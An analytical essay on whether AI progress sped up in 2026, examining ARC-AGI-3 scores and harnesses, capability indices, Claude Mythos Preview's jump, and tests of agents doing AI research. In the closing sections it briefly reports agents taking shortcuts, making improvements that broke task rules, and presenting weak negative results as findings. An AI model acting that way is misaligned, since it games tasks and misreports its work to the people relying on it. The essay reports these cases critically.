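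Later work found that the choice of metric doesn't explain every jump. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that on some tests, models did no better than guessing until their error in predicting text fell below a threshold, and then improved. They saw the same pattern with metrics that give partial credit.

Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is a reason to doubt that the underlying ability jumped, but a strict metric can still be the right one. A program with one wrong character may not run at all, so a smooth gain in reliability can suddenly make a model useful.

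### OpenAI's o3 in 2024

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, up from 5% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. Before the test, o3 had trained on puzzles that ARC Prize publishes for that purpose. With 172 times as much computing power, it scored 87.5%, so its score depended partly on how much computing power OpenAI used.

The comparison with 5% also leaves out other kinds of system. In 2020, a competition entry scored about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In 2024, a system that kept training its model during the test scored 53.5%. o3 was tested on a different set of hidden puzzles, so the scores aren't exactly comparable, but its lead over the best earlier system was probably closer to 20 points than to 70.

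Even so, o3's result did reflect a new and better method. Unlike GPT-4o, o3 reasoned at length before answering. Making earlier models larger had barely helped, and ARC Prize reports that in March 2026 the newest language models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 without that kind of reasoning.

### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

Each ARC-AGI-3 game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. ARC Prize has published 25 of the 135 games. It keeps the rest hidden, using 55 to test companies' models and 55 for its competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately unlike them, so that practice on the public games helps less.

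The scoring makes a sudden rise more likely. For each level an AI completes, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a typical successful human needed by the number the AI needed, and squares the result. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels also count for more. In a five-level game, the first level contributes one fifteenth of the score and the last a third.

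An AI that completes only the first of five levels, taking twice as many actions as a person, scores 1.7% for the game. At that pace, it scores 10% for completing three levels and 25% for completing all five. If it completes all five in the same number of actions as a person, it scores 100%. A model can therefore learn a good deal about these games before its score rises much.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game beat it. The human score of 100% therefore doesn't mean that a typical person beats every game. Only 2 of the 14 people who tried one public game, bp35, finished it. In July, OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the public games under the rules for AI.

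### The scores from March to November

ARC Prize's paper on the test gives the best score at launch as 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6, while the launch announcement gives 0.26%. Karten's *Continual Harness* reports that the record was still only 1.5% by 30 June. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the later results on ARC Prize's standard harness.

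The table uses the logistic formula to convert the standard scores back into ability minus difficulty. Its last column shows results on harnesses adapted to each company's models.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Ability minus difficulty | Adapted harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | −5.3 | |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | −4.2 | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | −2.5 | |
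| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | −0.8 | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 0.5 | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 0.0 | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 1.5 | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 0.9 | 100% |

Astra's gain looks less exceptional on the logistic scale. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.5 had scored 0.4%, so Sol's 7.8% was a gain of about 7 points, while Astra gained 55 points over Sol. Both gains were about 3 units on the logistic scale. If Astra's ability jumped, then Sol's had jumped by about as much, even though its gain in points looks modest.

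But the logistic curve doesn't fully explain the jump. The best score rose by about 1.1 units between late March and the end of June, by 4.7 in the next two months or so, and by 0.9 in the two months after that. Steady growth would have spread these gains more evenly. The conversion is only rough, because the scores combine levels completed with actions used, and because tiny differences in scores near zero become large differences in units. The two figures for March, 0.26% and 0.5%, are 0.7 units apart, but that gap is too small to account for the 4.7-unit rise in the summer.

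### What the two harnesses do

The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. A model can keep notes from one move to the next, but the harness discards its private reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that this hurt GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had to work out the game again before every move, using only a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest part of that record once it passed 175,000 characters.

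OpenAI ran the same model, Sol, with two settings changed. It kept the model's private reasoning between moves, and it summarized long records instead of cutting them off. Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text.

Chollet of ARC Prize told The Decoder that general settings like these are fair if they're available to every customer and the company reports the settings and the cost. He ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge about the test. ARC Prize now tests some models both with and without the company's own settings, and calls the version with them a provider adapter.

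Astra's score depended more on the harness than on how much the model reasoned. On the standard harness, ARC Prize measured 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra scored 96.7% on the adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none". The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

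The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, although The Decoder notes that OpenAI's models may have been at a disadvantage in July because ARC Prize ran them through an older interface. The adapter score is a better guide to what the model can do in OpenAI's own products, which use the same settings.

Constantin points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores come from different harnesses. This makes the effect of changing the harness look like part of the new model's gain. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% with Sol to 62.7% with Astra. At maximum effort, moving Astra from the standard harness to the adapter raised its score from 62.7% to 98.6%. That is 3.7 units on the logistic scale, more than the 3 units between Sol and Astra on the standard harness, though the scale is very sensitive near 100%.

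Some of the ability may also have existed before Astra. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that they had scored 99% on the public games with two existing Claude models. One of these, Opus 4.8, had officially scored 1.5%. Their harness had the models write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against the game so far, and use it to plan. When the first model did badly on a game, the harness tried the other and kept the better score.

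This result is weaker evidence than an official score, because the public games are easier and anyone can study them while designing a harness. ARC Prize has seen a harness from Duke University raise Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but leave it at 0% on another. So the older models could do much more than their official scores suggested, but only when the harness suited the game.

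### What targeted engineering can achieve

The ARC Prize 2026 competition is a good test of how far people can raise a score by working on one benchmark. ARC Prize required entrants to publish their code and run it without internet access, so they couldn't use models such as GPT or Claude. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the original puzzles, the winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85%. Tufa Labs won the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, slightly more than GPT-6.2 Astra scored on the standard harness. The games and harnesses differed, but a small team had evidently reached a similar level on this test without a leading company's model.

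Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. It used an open Qwen model, compressed to run on a few graphics chips. For ARC-AGI-2, several agents independently wrote and tested programs to solve each puzzle, and another agent revised their answers. For ARC-AGI-3, the agents tested guesses about the rules in short bursts of moves and saved the confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices of this kind rather than to any single one.

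Better models helped too. The 2025 winners had used a model with 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, while Frieder's model had 176 billion. We therefore can't tell from the competition how much of the improvement came from the engineers and how much from the general progress of open models. Entrants may also have used AI to write some of their code. But small models can also do well on these tests. Faisal mentions one with just 76 million parameters that scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard, more than the 2025 winner scored on the private one.

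An even simpler program did well in a trial competition for ARC-AGI-3 in the summer of 2025, scoring 12.58% on three hidden games. It used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, and explored the games by trying those. When the full test came out the following March, no leading language model reached 1%. The small network was not more intelligent in general, but it had a strategy for this kind of game, which the language models, running without a specialised harness, lacked.

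Training can also prepare a model for a particular test, whether or not the company intends it to. ARC Prize believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the model used the test's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although neither the numbering nor the test was mentioned in the prompt. A company could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and learn from the solutions a program confirmed as correct. The test's hidden puzzles would then differ from those the model had trained on only in their details.

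ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 to make this harder, but people's work on the test could still have reached Astra by another route. ARC Prize expects companies to build the best general ideas from harnesses into their models. This happened with step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way of prompting models before OpenAI trained o1 to do it unprompted. Astra's way of playing resembles the method that Zeng and colleagues put into a harness two months earlier. There's no public evidence that OpenAI borrowed the method, and the company may well have arrived at it independently.

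All this makes jumps more likely under steady progress, so they are weaker evidence of acceleration. In the earlier illustration, a jump with a 60% chance under acceleration and a 30% chance under steady progress raised the probability of acceleration from 20% to 33%. If the competition results persuade someone that concentrated effort often produces such jumps, and they increase the 30% to 50%, the same jump should raise their probability of acceleration from 20% to only 23%.

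### The case that the gain is real

Neither the harness nor the shape of the logistic curve can account for the whole difference between Sol and Astra. Both models played hidden games on the standard harness, and Astra scored eight times as high. The adapter contains no advice about the games, so Astra's 99.9% score with it must come from what the model can do when it remembers its own reasoning.

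ARC Prize also looked at how Astra played and found that it used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, which random exploration would be very unlikely to achieve. As Astra explored an unfamiliar game, it wrote down the mechanics as compact logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of the game and plan its moves. In one game, it recorded the direction of a hub and the lengths of the mechanisms around it, and linked each operation to the control that produced it. The test's designers set out to measure this ability, which is useful well beyond puzzle games.

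The comparison with people is limited because ARC Prize counts only actions that affect the game, so an AI can reason for as long as it likes between moves. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game. The people in the study usually played each game for less than ten minutes, and ARC Prize paid them less than $20 per game, including the bonus for solving it. Astra learned the rules with fewer experiments than they did, but it used far more resources to interpret the results.

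Gary Marcus, who had criticised the earlier game-playing programs for relying on human knowledge, accepted in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that multiple reports pointed to a genuine advance. He had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit, symbolic models of the world, and he felt vindicated that Astra appeared to build them. But he said that "THE key question" was how robust the ability is, and that success on the test didn't prove general intelligence. He expected Astra to do best where a program can check the answers and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He also complained that OpenAI had revealed little about how the system works, and called his own assessment very tentative.

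Further gains on ARC-AGI-3 can't settle Marcus's question, because the best models already score close to the maximum on the adapted harness. Combined indices such as the Epoch Capabilities Index draw on many benchmarks, so they depend less on one test's scoring or harness. New tests would also help. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones. If existing models do well on it before anyone has had time to prepare them, that will be better evidence of a general gain in ability than Astra's 99.9%.

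## Whether one jump marks a faster trend

Even if a combined index measured general ability perfectly, its newest score couldn't distinguish a faster trend from a single step up.

On a hypothetical index, the best score rises 15 points a year, or 2.5 points every two months. A new model arrives two months after the last one and scores 7.5 points higher, which puts it 5 points above the old trend line. If the jump was a one-off gain, later models will stay 5 points above that line. If the trend has become steeper, the gap will widen with each new model. The table shows the total gain each hypothesis predicts, counted from the last model on the old trend line.

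| Months later | Old line | One-off gain | Slope doubles | Slope triples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 15 | 22.5 |
| 12 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 45 |

The new model's 7.5 points fit a one-off gain and a tripled slope equally well. They also fit a doubled slope if the measured score is 2.5 points too high, which is an ordinary error for such an index. A one-off gain and a doubled slope predict the same score at four months, so a second model might not distinguish them, but the predictions differ by 10 points after a year.

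The size of the apparent speed-up also depends on when we start measuring. Suppose the gain was one-off. Progress looks three times as fast as before if we measure from the previous model (7.5 points in two months), twice as fast if we start two months earlier (10 points in four months), and only a third faster if we start a year before the new model (20 points in twelve months).

### How the index puts models on one scale

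Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models score close to the maximum, so no single test can show a long trend. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many of them together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the December 2025 paper behind it, uses the same logistic formula that relates ability to scores on one test, but gives each benchmark its own steepness:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−steepness × (ability − difficulty)))

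A test that mixes easy and hard tasks has a low steepness.

We can compare the difficulty of different tests when the same model has taken them. Suppose two tests have a steepness of 1, and model A scores 50% on the easy one and 5% on the hard one. A's ability then equals the difficulty of the easy test and is 2.9 units below that of the hard test. If model B took only the hard test and scored 50%, its ability is 2.9 units above A's. Real scores don't fit together this neatly, so a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. The researchers had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark.

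The scale's zero and unit are conventions, as they are for temperature. Epoch AI sets its public index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The fit doesn't use release dates, yet the abilities of the best models rose roughly linearly over time and closely tracked the logarithm of METR's time horizons.

A straight line on this scale is weaker evidence of a constant pace than it looks. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 may not be the same improvement as going from 85 to 100. The formula determines how far apart two models are, and a different one could bend the line without changing the models' order, so a change of slope could come from the measurement. The essay adds that agreement between the ECI and time horizons might not rule this out, because both could share the same distortion.

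### How soon a change of slope would show

The Rosetta Stone researchers tested their method on invented data, so they knew when progress had sped up. In one example, they spread 600 imaginary models over ten years and doubled the rate at which ability grew from the start of 2027. They gave each model a random quarter of 30 benchmarks and added noise. They then fitted two straight lines to the best models' estimated abilities, let the computer choose where the lines met, and counted an acceleration as detected if the second line was steep enough compared with the first.

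In the main case, the method detected the doubling about three months after it began. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did.

The size of the acceleration hardly affected how soon the method detected it. It found a fourfold speed-up only slightly sooner than a twofold or an eightfold one. The researchers called this surprising and gave no reason, but their set-up suggests two. The method can't fit a second line until it has some models from after the break, however steep that line is. The simulated benchmarks also kept getting harder at only the old pace, so models that improved very fast would soon score above 95% on them. The simulation discarded such scores, which would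 leave few usable ones.

The method detected acceleration quickly but also raised many false alarms. On data with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average. Even if it never missed a real doubling, an alarm would favour acceleration by only about 2.6 to 1, enough to raise someone's estimate of the probability of acceleration from 20% to 40%. The three-month figure also assumes a sudden change in the trend and about 60 new models a year, far more than any one company releases. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cautions that real accelerations might be more gradual.

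On real data, the method found a break in April 2024, after which ability grew 1.95 times as fast, just short of the researchers' threshold of 2. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score on the public index went from rising by about 8 points a year to about 15, but warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a smaller acceleration in METR's time horizons, of 40% in October 2024.

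A one-off gain and a faster trend can also occur together. In April 2026 Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each of its measures and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On the three measures that had accelerated, the best fit was two separate lines, one for reasoning models such as o3 and one for all others. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves also did well, so the exact shape remains uncertain.

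They don't establish the cause either. The timing counts against reasoning models, which seem the obvious explanation. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out that time horizons began growing faster around February or March 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, that September. Several models without built-in reasoning are already on the faster line.

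### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it decided not to release to the public. In the system card, its report on the model's tests, Anthropic introduced its own version of the index, the AECI. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The AECI scores of the company's best models had followed a nearly straight line for two years, and Mythos Preview scored above that line.

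*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post, estimates from Anthropic's graph that the previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored about 153 points in February and that Mythos Preview scored about 161. At the earlier pace, a gain of 8 points would have taken about six months instead of two. On a later version of the graph, the gain looks closer to 7 points.

Like the Rosetta Stone researchers, Anthropic fitted two lines, but it set the break manually, trying each of the three preceding models. With the break at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times. With the break at Opus 4.6, only one model later, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.28 times. The blog post's title is based on the higher figure, since two months at 4.28 times the old pace equal about eight and a half months of earlier progress. A one-off gain would also make the slope steeper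 when the break is later, because the same gain would be spread over less time.

Over such a short period, the announcement date also matters. A gain of 8 points in two months is a rate of 48 points a year, but if Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the rate would have been 32. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may have announced the model unusually early in its development because it didn't have to prepare the model for release. The score was also uncertain, because most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview and few could measure its ability precisely.

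The jump seemed to disappear when the writer Ramez Naam had a Claude model convert Anthropic's scores to Epoch's public scale. Mythos Preview came out at about 161, close to the trend. The conversion may contain errors, since its score for the older Claude 3 Opus doesn't match Epoch's. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guessed that the two indexes gave different results because Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks. But a reader replied that the converted score came from Anthropic's own data, so a different mix of tests can't explain the difference.

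The charts probably differ because they compare Mythos Preview with different models. Anthropic's graph shows only its own earlier models, whereas the public trend also includes OpenAI's and Google's. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* gives Anthropic's February model 156 points and an OpenAI model from March 160. A score of 161 would then be a 5-point gain for Anthropic but a 1-point gain for the field. When a company is catching up, its scores will rise faster than its rivals' for a while, even if AI as a whole is advancing no faster than before.

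Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which was about 1 point above the old trend line by the company's calculation, compared with 5.8 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that the next model in the series, Opus 4.8, also scored below Mythos Preview. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz took Opus 4.7's score as a sign that Mythos Preview owed its lead to its larger size. If so, the jump was a one-off gain from moving to a bigger class of model.

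Opus 4.7 is weak evidence that Mythos Preview hadn't sped up Anthropic's research, although some people also cited it for that claim. Anthropic had probably used Mythos Preview internally for a while before announcing it, but most of the work on Opus 4.7 must have come before that use began.

Anthropic says of the jump that "the gains we can identify are confidently attributable to human research". The people involved confirmed in interviews with the company that they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate in public, because the research is commercially sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more detail. The statement covers only the gains Anthropic could trace, and the company had a stake in the answer, because dramatic acceleration caused by AI would have crossed a threshold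 in its safety policy. Still, because a slope can't show who did the research, this is the only evidence here that bears directly on the cause.

Anthropic added that the slope up to Mythos Preview could reflect help only from earlier models. Any effect Mythos Preview had on research would appear in its successors.

### Four explanations

Todd considered four explanations for the jump.

The jump might be chance, or Anthropic might have been catching up. One score has little effect on the best estimate of a trend, and Anthropic had been behind on the public index. Many other technologies have also had sudden gains, including the ten century-sized jumps that AI Impacts found. AI Impacts searched for jumps instead of sampling technologies at random, so its count can't be used to estimate the chance of a jump in any one year, or how often progress stayed faster afterwards. But it does show that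 jumps far larger than this one have happened without any technology improving itself. Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend, compared with five years for the 2007 jump in chess programs.

Anthropic might instead have used an unusually large amount of computing power to train the model. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested to Todd that it was about five times larger. A company can't keep multiplying its training runs at that rate, so some of the gain would have come early, and later models would improve more slowly or return towards the old trend. But the training run may not have been unusually large. Greenblatt guessed that it took about 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, roughly in line with the industry's long-run trend, though it may have been above Anthropic's own.

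Another possibility is that models are acquiring general skills for long tasks, such as planning and correcting their own errors. A model that can manage a project of several weeks might then need little further improvement to manage one of several months, and progress on such tasks would keep speeding up. A reader of Todd's essay objected that people don't develop this way, since a junior programmer who becomes good at tasks lasting weeks isn't automatically as good as a senior one at guiding a large project for a year.

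The last explanation is that AI had made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they could advance three times as fast. Todd doubted this because he estimated that AI tools had sped up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2. He thought chance and a large training run were the most plausible explanations, but he didn't rule out the others.

He listed five things to watch over the following three months:

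- Mythos Preview's time horizon at an 80% success rate
- whether the next one or two big models were also above the trend
- whether Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its recent pace
- better estimates of how much AI helps researchers
- whether the price of computing power kept rising

The next models' scores are the most direct evidence of whether the trend has become steeper. If the jump came from chance, catching up or one large training run, the gap between later models and the old trend line should stop growing. If it came from general agent skills or from AI doing research, the gap should widen. To tell those two causes apart, we would also need the estimates of how much AI helps researchers. Revenue and the price of computing power are less useful, because a single much better model could raise both by increasing demand for AI services and chips.

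### What followed

Time horizons did not clearly show whether the trend had sped up. Todd had expected Mythos Preview to manage tasks of about 6 hours at an 80% success rate and about 40 hours at 50%, but METR's longest task took only 30 hours. According to a summary by Globaia, METR had measured a horizon of roughly 17 hours by April 2026, but it considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable.

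In June, Claude Mythos 5 became the next model to beat Mythos Preview on Anthropic's index, scoring 161.3 points compared with 158.9 for the best version of its predecessor. It was about as far above the old trend line as Mythos Preview had been, which Anthropic took to mean that the line had "simply shifted up" and kept its slope. The company argued that Mythos 5 should have been further above the line if the jump had started a compounding acceleration. METR (2026) also found its results consistent with a "roughly on-trend capability advancement", although its tasks weren't hard enough to put an upper limit on what the model could do.

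Mythos 5 came two months after Mythos Preview and scored 2.4 points higher. The old slope predicts a gain of about 2.7 points, the slope of 28.8 points a year (the 1.86-fold increase) predicts 5.0, and the slope of 67.4 predicts 11.6. Anthropic's error ranges suggest a standard deviation of roughly 2.5 points for the gain, if the errors in the two scores are mostly independent. The observed gain is then several hundred times as likely under the old slope as under the steepest one, but less than twice as likely as under the 1.86-fold increase.

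So by June, a fourfold speed-up was very unlikely, but a near doubling was still quite possible. Results from more models have since made a one-off gain alone look less likely. METR's November assessment, which included unreleased Anthropic models, put the slope at about twice its earlier value. However, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the scores quite well.

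## Whether skill on the tested task carries over to AI research

Faster progress in mathematics or puzzle games, even if it lasts, is evidence of a trend toward self-improvement only if the same skills help to build better AI. Chess programs overtook every human player decades ago, but playing chess well didn't enable them to design better chess programs. Skill in mathematics is more likely to carry over, because AI research also involves a lot of technical problem-solving.

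### The argument from mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that AI will soon repeat in AI research the progress it has made in mathematics. He recalls that in 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve any problems in a high school competition. In 2025 they won Olympiad gold. In autumn 2026 an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

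In October 2026 OpenAI also released manuscripts that solved or made progress on 372 open problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. So the model made headway on about 9% of them with very little guidance.

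The release didn't show that the model could decide which problems were worth solving. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence" that current systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts that AI has advanced most where its answers are easy to verify, such as in finding counterexamples, but argues that this limitation matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so inventing group theory was worth more than settling any number of minor conjectures. AI companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training more efficient or models smarter, and they can use a change that works even if they can't explain why.

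Patel thinks mathematics and AI research both reward persistence and wide knowledge of neighbouring fields. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. Many people had already noticed that attention, its central mechanism, helps a model pass information across long sequences. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and friend of Patel's, believes someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If he is right, a patient search through combinations of known ideas might have found it. But Douglas already knows which combination worked, while a researcher in 2015 would have had to pick it out from many that didn't.

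Experiments by the AI company Prime Intellect are consistent with both points. Its agents, which had no internet access, tried to improve a training program. None produced a fundamentally new method, and the techniques in the best solutions resembled ones already in the literature. Yet some models did much better than others because they chose better experiments, ran them more carefully and interpreted noisy results better. Interpreting noisy results is of little use in mathematics, where a proof doesn't succeed or fail by chance.

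Cindy Wu also objected, in a reply to Patel on X, that someone has to define a metric before an AI can improve it. She thinks most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. Patel answered in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, already has such a measure in the model's error on text it hasn't seen. He also suggested measuring how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

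The reply is convincing for pre-training. It is weaker for learning games, because ARC-AGI-3 already tests that ability, and changing the harness was enough to greatly change Astra's score. Patel says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor, so he isn't claiming that skill at mathematics carries over to everything. His argument depends on AI research having good measures of success, as mathematics does.

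### What a cheap check makes possible

OpenAI's model failed to make progress on about ten problems for every one on which it succeeded. That hardly matters if checking a proof costs little, since the company can discard the failures. But if a model proposed new training methods with the same success rate, and testing each one took a $100,000 experiment, each success would cost about $1.1 million. Noise in the results could also make some failures look like successes.

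In a Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt estimates that models' time horizon is about 20 times as long on easily checked software tasks as on METR's tests. He attributes the gap mainly to easy checking, because an AI can write tests for such a task and keep improving its program until they pass. It still makes bad decisions, but the tests reveal many of them before they do lasting damage.

Easy checking also helps in training, because a company can automatically reward a model for correct work. Greenblatt thinks this helps less than the model being able to check its own work. Models do far better on tasks they can check themselves than on tasks only their trainers can check. The gap between the second group and tasks that are hard for anyone to check is much smaller.

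He also estimates that models' time horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies is a third to a half as long as on METR's tests. Together, the two estimates imply that the horizon on easily checked software tasks is 40 to 60 times as long as on typical work at an AI company. A model that completes half of easily checked three-month software projects might then manage only a day or so of typical company work.

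Some AI research can be checked cheaply. A programmer can compare a faster version of an experiment with a slow version known to be correct, and a team can test new prompts on an inexpensive benchmark. But testing a change to a full-scale training run requires expensive experiments. Other work depends on judgement about which idea to try or what a result means. Greenblatt calls this "taste" and considers models poor at it.

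His own trials fit this account. The agents that did months of work on his two software projects made only a few days to a little over a week of progress on an AI research task whose results were easy to check. They had trouble finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and they spent most of their time on small adjustments. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because others had already heavily optimised the research task, leaving little room for improvement.

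Greenblatt believes that much current progress in AI research comes from fairly uninteresting work, and that very fast engineers with mediocre taste would speed it up a lot, so he doesn't conclude that the field is safe from automation. Even if AI became extraordinarily good only at tasks that are easy to check, it might find large improvements through small, cheap experiments.

### Tests on AI research itself

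Several groups have tested agents directly on AI research. Agents do reasonably well when given a program and a number to improve, but much worse when they have to invent a method or decide what would answer a question.

RSI Bench, from the company Scale AI, tests the first kind of work. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 tasks contributed by about 60 AI researchers, on topics such as choosing training data and making models cheaper to run. Agents get a working program and up to 12 hours' use of an H100, a powerful AI chip. A hidden test then measures how far they have closed the gap between the original program's score and the best possible score. On a task where the original program solves 11% of problems, an agent that reaches 74% has closed 71% of the gap (63 points out of 89).

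GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of 13 models, closed 29.7% of the gap on average, and Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. No model averaged more than 6.2% on pre-training tasks, even though pre-training has the clear measure of success that Patel relies on. The agents stopped early, tested the wrong ideas and took shortcuts.

The low percentages don't necessarily mean that the agents did badly compared with people, because a perfect score may be impossible for anyone. For example, an agent that reduces the error in predicting text from 3.0 to 2.8 closes less than 7% of the gap to zero, but no model can reach zero because text is partly unpredictable. Scale also accepted only tasks that were still hard for leading models.

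Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* (2026) uses a different measure and gives more favourable results for one kind of pre-training. Agents had 24 hours on one chip to improve a program that trains a small language model. Claude Fable 5.2 beat the published reference result, which came from a model people designed in 2019. But the strongest submissions relied on components that are now standard, so they show that agents can apply known methods well, not that they can invent new ones. Another task tested post-training, the further training that follows pre-training. Agents had to improve an open model's answers to finance questions, but 20 of the 27 models tested scored zero, and several made the open model much worse.

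Epoch AI tested invention more directly by asking agents to match a discovery they hadn't seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a post-training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to develop a new technique that beat a strong existing one, with 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

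On a generous reading, Sol's best method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% after Epoch adjusted for the slowdown and excluded improvements that broke the rules. Even that gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the paper during training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing the technique from memory. It still fell short of the original result, as did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the text of the paper. So the agents had trouble carrying out an idea they already had, not just coming up with one.

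Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents even more freedom. The agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and the other on detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for using the model and further credits for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

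They gave the two papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents did nearly all of the engineering unaided, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty rented machines, but their research judgement was poor. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents abandoned promising ideas after small, weak tests, then presented the negative results as findings. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats. They finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. A second trial of one question, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways.

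Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They might also have preferred their own approach. More fundamentally, Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how much the development of leading AI models depends on open-ended research. If that development consists mostly of improving results on well-defined measures, as Patel thinks, these rejections matter less than RSI Bench does.

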